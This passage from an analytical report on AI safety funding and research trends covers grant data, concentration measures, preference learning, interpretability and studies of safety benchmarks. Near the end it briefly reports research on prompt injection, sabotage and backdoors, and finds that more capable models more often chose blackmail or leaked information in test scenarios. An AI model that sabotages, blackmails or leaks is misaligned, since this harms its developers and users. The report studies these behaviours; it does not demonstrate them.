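The raw records suggest that support collapsed. After correction, spending nearly tripled in year 2 and then fell by less than a third.

Spreading multi-year grants over their duration also lowers the well-known 2017 peak in Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, this giving rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was one general support grant to OpenAI. If that grant is spread over three years, the 2017 figure drops to $23.2 million. Someone studying a particular agenda might exclude the grant altogether, because OpenAI could spend it on anything.

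### From $9 million to more than $1 billion

Estimates of the field's total funding have grown enormously, but they count different things.

| Year | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | Spending on AI safety, as estimated by the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Money from effective altruism sources, as estimated by the careers charity 80,000 Hours |
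| 2024 | $111 million | Grants from eight named sources, plus $1 million for others |
| 2025 | About $566 million | Giving by the eight funders with a positive figure in Manifund's table |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Expected giving by 13 funders in the same table |

The 2017 estimate can't include the OpenAI grant, since a third of that grant is more than $9 million. The apparent fivefold rise from 2024 to 2025 also comes largely from a change of method. The 2024 total includes $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, based on its public database. In the 2025 total, the Open Philanthropy figure is $409 million, which includes a fund for opportunities across several catastrophic risks.

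Coefficient Giving's own figures are a better measure of growth because one organization applied the same definition throughout. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These are commitments, so spending will rise more slowly.

Broader definitions give even larger totals. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. This implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, at least four times the 2024 total in the table. The comparison doesn't break down the AI figure, so it's hard to say which grants account for the difference.

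### Two figures for Open Philanthropy in 2024

An October 2024 analysis found that Open Philanthropy had given $28 million for technical AI safety that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. A broader estimate, from a funding overview updated in January 2025, was $63.6 million.

Timing explains part of the gap, since $28 million would have become about $34 million if giving had continued at the same rate through November and December. The remaining $30 million or so must come from the overview's wider definition, from grants that appeared in the database late, or from unusually large grants at the end of the year. The wider definition probably matters most, because it covered work on risks from advanced AI generally, including training programmes and general support for organizations, which the narrower analysis may have left out.

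The choice of total changes how important evaluations appear. The October analysis implies that about $19 million went to evaluations and benchmarks. This is 68% of its own total but only 30% of the broader one, and 11% of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports for 2024. All three percentages could be correct. The first is a share of the funder's technical research grants, while the other two are shares of its wider AI safety giving and may miss evaluation grants from late in the year.

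The narrow figure is more useful for tracking funding by agenda over time, because most of the additional money can't be assigned to a research topic. But the analyst should repeat the count once the database is more complete. Even figures for past years change. SFF now reports $41 million in total giving for 2024, about twice the $19.9 million in the overview.

### How concentrated the funding is

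To measure concentration, square each funder's share of the total and add the squares:

C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

C is 1 if one funder provides all the money and 1/n if n funders give equal amounts. The inverse, 1/C, is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. Manifund's table from November 2026 is the most complete recent list.

| Funder | Description | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026 expected, $ million | Share |
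|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker and adviser | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled European fund | not given | – | 100 | 5.4% |
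| SFF | Grants for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds for several donors | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| Five smaller funders | Small grants | 7 | 1.3% | 33 | 1.8% |

(The last row combines BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund with its successor. These are four rows in the original table, since the successor shares a row with the fund it replaced.)

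C is 0.54 for 2025, equivalent to 1.8 funders of equal size, and 0.33 for 2026, equivalent to three. Philanthropic funding therefore seems to be becoming less concentrated, even though Coefficient Giving's contribution is more than doubling.

The forecast for 2026 is uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November, and C would be 0.42 without its $250 million. Longview's $200 million is a target from hiring materials it has since taken down. Forecasts can also be too low: SFF expected its main round to distribute $14–28 million but recommended $63 million.

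The answer also depends on whether "funder" means the organization that chooses grants or the donor who pays for them. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, about a fifth of its giving across all causes. If the same fraction applied to AI and came from many small donors, C for 2025 would fall from 0.54 to 0.35. Counting by donor would have the opposite effect on some money in the 2026 table, because Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's main round and about $5 million of Lightcone Commons' first round. These two funds are therefore less independent of Coefficient Giving than they appear.

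Funders also do not decide independently. Coefficient Giving says many grantees want less than half of their funding from any single source, so a dollar from another donor can make room for about a dollar from Good Ventures. If a small donor withdraws, an agenda could therefore lose about twice what that donor gave.

### What grant records leave out

Companies do much of the field's research but rarely report what it costs. Safety teams at four companies cost an estimated $32 million in 2023, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is the teams' probable size multiplied by the cost per employee, which was assumed to be about twice the employee's salary, based on the tax returns of two non-profits.

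The same method gives a much larger figure now. At $400,000 to $600,000 per person, the roughly 373 safety staff that Olson counted at four companies in March 2026 would cost $149–224 million a year. If OpenAI had 25 safety staff, as the September 2025 list estimated, rather than 200, the range would be $79–119 million. Neither range adequately accounts for computing power, which may cost more than the staff. Analysts can use these figures as a rough comparison, but should not add them to the grant total or treat a company-led agenda as unfunded.

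Private philanthropy also leaves gaps in the record. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors, so that it can support confidential projects. Trace estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million but can itemize only 9% of it. A breakdown of funding by agenda over time should list the other 91% as unknown, because dividing it among agendas in proportion to the visible grants would assume that the hidden grants resemble the visible ones.

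Investments need their own column because investors expect a return. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. Coefficient Giving also invests in AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. A search of its AI grants could miss such an investment, and a search by recipient might find a gift to a malaria charity.

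*A Genealogy of AI Safety* claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. This may have been true that year, particularly if one counts Britain's £100 million announcement in full, but it doesn't describe the years since well. The five public sources listed earlier total $309 million over the log's whole period, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2025 alone. The log includes only itemized grants, and itemized lists miss more private money than public.

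### Does money lead research or follow it?

A rise in grants followed by a rise in papers could mean that the grants paid for the papers. But funders also choose agendas that already look promising, and a breakthrough in AI can attract money and researchers at the same time.

The simplest test is whether funding grows before or after the number of papers does. For each agenda, the analyst correlates the growth of funding in one year with the growth of papers k years later, for several values of k. Funding tends to come first if the correlation is highest when k is 1 or 2, and to follow if it is highest when k is negative. But ten years of data give only nine growth rates, and each year of lag leaves one fewer pair to compare, so the best value of k can easily be due to chance.

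Timing can rule out an explanation more easily than it can confirm one. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers more than tripled from 2023 to 2024, so Coefficient Giving's larger budget in 2025 can't have caused that rise. Earlier grants could have, since Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety reached $81.7 million in 2021 and some of those grants lasted several years.

Coefficient Giving's own account suggests that its recent funding followed research. It says it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI systems had made technical safety work more valuable, and that it was catching up in 2025. More capable systems also gave researchers better models to study, so papers and grants could have increased together even if neither affected the other.

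*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that interpretability receives about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. But the $1 million figure understates the funding too much to support this conclusion. Open Philanthropy gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability in November 2023 alone, and companies such as Anthropic pay for large interpretability teams. The apparent mismatch may reflect missing records more than funders' priorities.

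Funding can precede a research agenda without having been given for it, and Redwood Research may be an example. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists Open Philanthropy grants to Redwood of $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, and dates Redwood's formal agenda on AI control to 2023. A lag test would show that the money came first, but the donor could have been backing a team that later chose the agenda. To distinguish the two, an analyst would need to check whether the grant descriptions mention control.

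Funders' success stories are weaker evidence. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising post for Manifund's grant programme, describes how $143,000 helped start the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The early grant may well have mattered, but Manifund picked this case because it turned out well.

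#### Funded and unfunded applicants

A stronger test compares people who received grants with similar applicants who did not. In its first round, grantmaking.ai, a funding project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications and funded 33 projects. Its reviewers endorsed 91. If all the funded projects were among those 91, 58 endorsed projects did not receive a grant. Those 58 would be a much fairer comparison group than the 143 projects that reviewers screened out.

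Even so, the groups are small. Suppose that two years later 60% of the funded applicants and 40% of the endorsed but unfunded ones are still publishing on their agenda. The 95% interval for that 20-point difference runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points, so chance could explain it. Unfunded applicants may also find money elsewhere, for example through Lightcone Commons, which imports applications from grantmaking.ai. That would make the effect of the first grant look smaller.

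The Long-Term Future Fund's records could support a similar test. The fund raised its minimum score for funding at the end of 2022 because it had less money available, and calculated that the new minimum would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Applicants who scored between the old and new minimums got money before the change and were turned down after it. Comparing these two groups would largely control for differences in quality, but ChatGPT was released at almost the same time and changed the prospects of both.

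#### Sudden changes

A sudden change in funding best shows how money affects research when its cause is unrelated to the research. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 almost meets this condition. The fund had given AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August, and some recipients had to return money. An analyst could compare agendas that relied heavily on FTX with agendas that had the same number of papers and a similar growth rate in 2021. If the first group grew more slowly from 2023, the loss of money probably mattered. Other donors replaced some of the lost grants, so a small difference would not prove that funding doesn't matter.

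Unexpectedly high funding is harder to interpret. SFF distributed $31.2 million in one track of its 2026 round, although it had expected to distribute $2–4 million. Applicants could hardly have planned for the extra money, but evaluators chose the amounts after reading the applications, so the increase may partly reflect the applications' quality.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In its call for technical AI safety proposals, Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 research areas and marked some of them to show its preferences. A star marks its favourites, which include control evaluations, backdoors, and alternatives to adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave). A dagger marks areas where proposals had to meet a high standard, and the call advised applicants to avoid these if they had a choice.

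Because the call's preferences are public and dated, an analyst can compare research areas before and after it. The analyst would label papers from several years by area, then divide the growth of the areas marked with a star by the growth of those marked with a dagger. Doing the same for the years before the call would show whether the starred areas were already growing faster.

| | 2022 papers | 2024 papers | 2026 papers | Growth 2022–2024 | Growth 2024–2026 |
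|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starred areas | 40 | 100 | 300 | 2.5-fold | 3-fold |
| Dagger areas | 50 | 100 | 200 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Starred ÷ dagger | | | | 1.25 | 1.5 |

After the call, the starred areas grew 1.5 times as fast. But they had already been growing 1.25 times as fast, so the estimated effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2, or 20% more papers than expected from the earlier pattern (300 rather than 250).

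The earlier trend matters because the areas Open Philanthropy starred were probably already growing before any grant arrived. Its call cites recent results in each starred area as reasons for interest. Subtracting the earlier trend helps only if that trend would have continued without the grants. A new model or a striking result in 2025 could have sped up one area and not another.

Researchers may also have switched topics. If the call led people to write 20 papers on starred topics that they would otherwise have written on dagger topics, the totals without the call would have been 280 and 220. The ratio of growth rates would then have been 1.27, almost the same as before the call. That shift would explain nearly the whole effect without any increase in total research.

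The unmarked areas help with both problems. If money and encouragement matter, these areas should grow less than the starred ones and more than the dagger ones, after allowing for earlier trends. The analyst could also separate the effect of the call's money from that of its advice. Researchers without a grant may read the list and switch to a favoured topic because a large funder thinks it important. If their papers on those topics increase as much as grantees' papers do, publishing the list may have mattered more than the money.

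Other funders complicate the comparison. Schmidt Sciences, for instance, ran its own calls on trustworthy AI, interpretability and multi-agent safety in 2026. With only 21 areas, one unusually successful area could also dominate the average, so the analyst should repeat the calculation leaving out each one in turn.

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published this comparison. Papers from work funded in 2025 were still coming out, and an analysis that stopped at 2025 would mostly cover research that began before the call. Open Philanthropy could make a later study much more convincing by releasing the number of applications in each area and reviewers' scores for the proposals it rejected.

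### Relabelling work to fit a call

A funding call rewards researchers for describing existing work in the funder's terms. If 50 of the 300 starred papers in the invented example would have appeared anyway under another label, relabeling would account for the call's entire apparent effect.

The temptation is greatest where neighbouring fields use similar methods. The 2025 call notes that control evaluations overlap considerably with security research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. A security researcher could present much the same experiment as a test of whether a model might sabotage its developers.

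Universities help their staff look for such openings. Ohio State's *Event Recap* describes a faculty briefing on opportunities from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, and mentions a $500,000 Schmidt award to three faculty members for AI safety research. The account shows that established researchers hear about the money and have a reason to emphasize whatever safety relevance their work has. Such briefings are routine, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone disguised old work.

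Strict criteria make relabelling harder. For work on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, the call requires a test against an adversary with full access to the model's internal values but not to the removed information. A researcher who adds this test has changed the research as well as its description. An analyst can look for relabelling by comparing each researcher's papers from before and after the call. If the experiments, datasets and references are nearly the same and only the title and abstract have changed, relabelling is likely. If the new papers use different tests and build on different literature, the call probably changed what the researchers did.

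Funders also rename themselves and their programs. Schmidt Sciences now runs its AI safety work as "Science of Trustworthy AI", and Macroscopic used to be called Polaris Ventures, so the list of funders needs the same check for aliases as the list of agendas.

### Funding acknowledgements

Many papers name their funders, but these acknowledgements don't reliably show which grants paid for which research. Authors may thank every current funder, regardless of which one paid for the work. Company employees usually have no grant to acknowledge. When money passes through a regranting fund, the paper may name the fund but not the original donor.

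A change in how a funder pays can also look like a change in how much it pays. Suppose a non-profit publishes 30 papers a year and names a donor in 27 of them because each project has its own grant. The donor then switches to general support of the same value, and the authors mention it in only 10 papers. Acknowledgements fall by 63%, but comparing them with the non-profit's accounts would show that the funding had not changed.

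Even an accurate acknowledgement doesn't show that the grant caused the paper. Researchers often apply for money using preliminary results, then thank the new funder when they publish. The analyst should therefore compare the grant's start date with the date of the paper's first public version. If the paper came out a month after the grant began, most of the work was almost certainly done before the money arrived.

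## Research directions that entered mainstream machine learning

Learning from human preferences began as a safety project and has since grown and been absorbed into mainstream machine learning. Companies now do most of this work, and their researchers rarely have a grant to acknowledge. Interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs, has also grown and is now common at mainstream conferences, but it has not been absorbed, since many of its researchers still form a separate community.

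### Learning from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks that people can judge but can't easily write down as a score. They showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games, and asked which clip came closer to the goal. They then trained a reward model, a network that gives each clip a score r, to predict the choices:

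P(people prefer A to B) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The reward model scored clips of a simulated robot. If one clip scored one point more than another, the predicted chance that people would prefer it was 73%, and a two-point lead raised this to 88%. Meanwhile, the robot learned by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it to do a backflip.

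The safety motive was explicit. Two of the six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the method is one answer to the problem of an objective that is impractical to check often. But the group acknowledged that it followed the basic approach of earlier research on reinforcement learning from preferences, so some of the ideas originally came from mainstream machine learning.

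OpenAI applied the method to summaries in 2020 and then to instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model that continued any text it received but often ignored what the user wanted. Contractors wrote sample answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to make this quantity large:

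r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x))

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give that answer. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

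Christiano and Leike, two of the six authors in 2017, were also among the 20 on the 2022 paper. The Jaccard index for the two author lists is only 8% (2 ÷ 24), but a third of the original group helped take the method into commercial language models, which is good evidence of a transfer.

Researchers with no such tie soon adopted the method. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models on human preferences in 2023. *Direct Preference Optimization*, published the same year by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. None of its six authors co-wrote the 2017 or 2022 paper. Because this work removes the reward model, an analyst who had defined the agenda as "reward modeling" would have counted it as a sign of decline, while one who had defined the agenda as "learning from comparisons"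 would have counted it as a sign of growth.

Preference training is now one of several stages that turn a raw language model into a product. Developers also train the model to imitate good answers and reward it for solving problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and code. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety puts such work under "iterative alignment", which it calls "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", and contrasts it with Anthropic's very coherent research on circuits. "Unselfconscious" is a good description of research that the mainstream has absorbed, since an engineer can tune a chatbot on user ratings for years without thinking of the job as AI safety.

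These adjectives record the curators' judgment. In 2025 the curators also changed their categories to depend less on well-known individuals and more on types of solution, which would make any agenda look a little more leaderless. They note that academics use "steerability" as a competing term for alignment, so a search for the founders' vocabulary would miss some of the researchers who use their ideas.

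Paper counts understate how far training on preference comparisons has spread. Silva and Oduro found 398 papers from 2020 to 2025 that were mainly about alignment training, but they counted only papers with safety as a central concern. A paper that uses preference comparisons to improve a model's prose or arithmetic would normally be classed as general machine learning. To track the method itself, an analyst would have to search for it in all 69,290 papers.

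### Interpretability

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier neuron by neuron. They argued that a network contains features, which respond to something recognizable such as a curve or a dog's head, and that the connections between features form circuits. In one circuit, a car detector responds most strongly when other neurons detect windows in the upper part of an image region and wheels in the lower part. They also conjectured that similar features and circuits would appear in other networks.

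The article came out in *Distill*, an online journal that stopped publishing in 2021. Olah had by then moved to Anthropic, where his team continued the research on language models and published much of it on its own website. A count of conference papers would have excluded most of this early work.

Other researchers had been studying the internals of language models for years, and those in natural language processing had held a regular workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how a second community, with closer ties to AI safety, grew up in parallel around circuits research. The paper distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the strictest technical sense, a mechanistic study makes a claim about what causes a model's behaviour. In a looser technical sense, it is any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer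 to membership of the newer community or, most broadly, to all interpretability research. According to the paper, the older community came to embrace the broadest use.

Counting papers by keyword may make existing work under a new name look like growth. Some of the rapid growth that Khanbayov and Kurban found for "mechanistic interpretability" could have come from language-processing researchers who kept their methods and adopted the newer name. One way to check would be to see how many researchers who published at BlackboxNLP before 2020 later used the word "mechanistic", and whether their experiments changed when they did.

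Silva and Oduro classified papers by content and still found a 22-fold rise from 2020 to 2025, so renaming can't account for all of the growth. Interpretability was their largest safety topic, with 761 papers. The newer community also gained workshops at the main conferences, including one at ICML in 2024 and one at NeurIPS in 2025. An agenda that is being absorbed should lose its separate venues, so the workshops suggest that mechanistic interpretability was still emerging as a distinct direction while its papers entered the mainstream.

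#### The rise of sparse autoencoders

One technique came to dominate this research. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron does. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these meanings. It rewrites x, the list of numbers that represents a network's internal state at one point, as a sum of directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each direction d should stand for one concept, and its f, which is zero or positive, gives the strength of that concept. There are many more directions than neurons, but training makes almost all the f values zero for any given input. In the simplest version, training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ), where a larger λ leaves fewer concepts active.

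Two groups, one at Anthropic, published autoencoder results on small language models in autumn 2023. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models, OpenAI did the same with GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large free collection of autoencoders for its open models.

In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give autoencoders lower priority. It had tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal state and found that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on that state, did better than one built on autoencoder features. The team did not rule out returning to the subject.

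The publication record for that year barely reflects the change. *Sparse Coding*, the 2025 *Shallow Review*'s entry on the technique, lists more than 40 papers and posts and estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents worked on it. Some of the papers must have been under way before the announcement. Others study the technique's weaknesses, such as "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features". Critical papers raise an agenda's count as much as enthusiastic ones do, so an analyst has to read at least the abstracts to tell whether a year with many publications went well for the agenda.

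Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote 12 of the papers on the same list, more than a quarter. If he and his co-authors moved to other topics, the count could drop sharply even if everyone else continued this work.

#### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In late 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues published "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability". According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, this approach gives up trying to reverse-engineer a model completely and uses proxy tasks to test whether its simpler tools work.

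Comparing the names on this post with those in *Sparse Coding* shows where the post's authors came from. Six of the eight also appear on sparse-autoencoder papers from the same year. If those six stopped working on autoencoders but stayed in interpretability, an analyst tracking only autoencoders would record six departures, while one tracking interpretability as a whole would record none.

Sparse autoencoders may also survive as a tool. The *Shallow Review* lists "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" under pragmatic interpretability. In that experiment, researchers trained a model with a hidden aim and asked other teams to find it, and some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders. "Circuit Tracing", a major 2025 paper in the *Sparse Coding* list, has 27 authors, 13 of whom also worked on the auditing experiment, so the two headings do not represent rival groups.

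It is still uncertain whether research on the technique has declined. DeepMind's decision and the published criticisms are evidence that one important team now gives it lower priority. Any drop in the number of papers would come too late to appear in the 2025 list.

### Comparing the two directions

The table lists the available figures, with sparse autoencoders in a separate column. An empty cell means no usable figure exists.

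| | Learning from human preferences | Interpretability | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 398 on alignment training, 2020–2025 | 761, 2020–2025 | More than 40 in a year, including posts |
| People (full-time equivalents) | More than 500 | 122 | 50–100 |
| Citations by outsiders | | | |
| Grants | | $2.6 million in one 2023 grant | |

Interpretability has nearly twice as many papers as preference learning, but preference learning has four times as many people working on it. The exact ratio of people means little, because the headcounts come from different sources and the one for preference learning includes ordinary product work. Still, one would expect this pattern if preference learning had become company practice and interpretability were still mainly a research topic, since companies need not publish what they learn from tuning a product.

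The citation row is empty because existing studies rank older works or average over the whole of AI safety. To fill it for preference learning, an analyst could count the papers each year that cite the 2017 paper and whose authors have never written with any of its six authors. Because researchers tend to stop crediting ideas that have become familiar, the analyst could also count papers that name the method without citing any founding paper.

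The only grant in the last row is from Open Philanthropy to EleutherAI. The row excludes company spending, so the empty cell beside it does not mean that preference learning received no funding.

### Adversarial robustness

A safety topic can be common at mainstream conferences even if it did not originate in the safety community. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2014) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Hundreds of researchers were soon designing attacks of this kind and defences against them. This literature was well under way before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016.

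AI safety and robustness research share authors. Two of the six people who wrote the 2017 preference paper, Tom Brown and Paul Christiano, also wrote *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) with Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to discover adversarial examples in 2014. A co-authorship network would therefore show a short path from AI safety to the centre of robustness research. The dates show that robustness research did not get its central idea from AI safety, but someone who assumed that ideas move from the smaller group to the larger one might report this as a second case of absorption.

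Some methods moved from mainstream machine learning into safety research. A standard attack on image classifiers uses gradients, which measure how small changes in the input affect the output, to find the most damaging change. Safety researchers later used gradients to find strings of text that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. Silva and Oduro count such attacks as safety research only when the target is a language model, so their figures would show this older idea as new safety work.

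A claim that an idea moved from AI safety into mainstream machine learning needs evidence of the order of events and of a specific route, such as a person who moved or a citation in an early user's paper. Shared authors and vocabulary are only a reason to look for that evidence. Preference learning meets this standard because the 2017 paper came before the method's use in language models, two of its authors worked on that use, and outsiders adopted it afterwards. The evidence doesn't support the same claim for robustness, where the mainstream work came first.

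### Whether absorption is success

Researchers who developed preference learning to make AI safer could reasonably regard its use in almost every chatbot as a success. The opposing view is that companies use it to make products more helpful and pleasant rather than safer, which may have little effect on the dangers that worried those researchers.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for the second view in *Safetywashing*, which examines whether safety tests measure anything beyond general capability. If a larger model automatically scores better on a safety test, a company can present an ordinary improvement as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. The question matters for the whole literature because 94% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found rely on automated metrics.

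The analysis had three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put each test on the same scale.
2. Combine each model's scores into one capabilities score, giving more weight to the tests that best separate the models. The weights come from the first principal component, the single combination that varies most across models. It accounted for 71% of the variation.
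3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, 0 that the orders are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

They repeated the last step using each model's training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 models. On every safety measure, a higher score means a safer model.

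| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Whether answers match human preferences | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| QuALITY | Reading long texts, used in research on oversight | 0.89 | 0.92 |
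| ANLI | Coping with deliberately difficult text | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get harmful answers | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues therefore conclude that about half of the safety tests, including those for human preferences, mostly measure capability. Others, such as tests of bias and resistance to attacks, do not.

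The label "robustness" covers both problems that tend to shrink as models get larger and problems that larger models leave unsolved. Among image models, accuracy on a fixed set of difficult photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to attacks designed for the particular model had a correlation of −0.42.

The choice of metric can make the same difference within a single topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, adds a calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. If model A always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its calibration error is 0 and its score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If model B always reports 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its score is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10, which is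 better than model A's even though model B is worse calibrated. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy across language models, but only 0.20 when they measured the calibration error alone.

#### How the label can survive a change of purpose

*Safetywashing* also describes how work gets a safety label. Companies want to look responsible, and researchers want to appeal to grant-makers. Papers by safety teams or well-known safety researchers may also count as safety research by default. An analyst who builds a corpus from their publication lists will repeat this default labeling unless someone checks each paper's topic.

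Ren and colleagues give scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, as one example of dilution. They argue that researchers increasingly use the term for feedback on a model's reasoning steps and for improving performance in mathematics. The number of papers using the term would then rise even if research on the original problem did not. The reverse happened with reward modeling, where work continued after the term had become rare.

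In their view, setting norms is a weak defence. Early researchers on image corruption proposed measures that account for a model's overall accuracy, but later studies drifted back to measures that don't.

#### Objections and replies

Readers raised several objections to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum summary of the work. One reader pointed out that a high correlation matters only if scores also differ substantially between models, since nobody can advertise a tiny improvement. The co-author who replied largely agreed and thought the paper could have explained this better.

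Another objection is that widespread adoption of a successful safety technique could itself produce a high correlation between safety and capability. Newer models are more capable and may also have received more safety training, so if every developer adopts a technique that works, safety and capability will rise together. The co-author accepted that the correlations depend on the models chosen and don't show causation. He added that an ideal training method would make every safety property improve with capability.

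A high correlation could thus be evidence of either failure or success. Results for base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots, help to distinguish the two. Their MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.64 with capability, compared with 0.79 for chat models. For TruthfulQA, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.81. Most of the association was present without chatbot training, so the spread of safety techniques probably explains only a small part of it. Sycophancy worsened with capability almost as strongly among base models as among chat models, so preference training is unlikely to be the main reason for that trend.

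The sample is also small, at 26 models. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 0.40, but with this many models, a measured correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.69. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models belong to the same families. The results near 0.8 or 0.9 are secure, but correlations near 0.40 can't be reliably classified as high or low.

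Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established tests. This is a serious gap, because the study can't show whether the 761 papers on interpretability amount to progress. Silva and Oduro's count, the best measure of activity, also leaves out some of the best evidence about progress, because it excludes the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, where Ren and colleagues published their paper.

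#### Later evidence from AI agents

More recent studies look at agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Their scores on the standard measure, F1, correlated with general knowledge at 0.76, but the share of harmless records they correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. F1 also rewards calling everything unsafe. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that did this would score 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results.

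They also found that small samples can be unreliable. The 0.16 figure had been 0.85 in their first nine models. With seven models, those that were safer on R-Judge seemed to be less safe on another test, AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

Some safety scores measured more than capability. After controlling for general knowledge, resistance to harmful tasks on AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so this is evidence for only one kind of safety. More knowledgeable models behaved worse in fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or information leaks (correlation −0.44).

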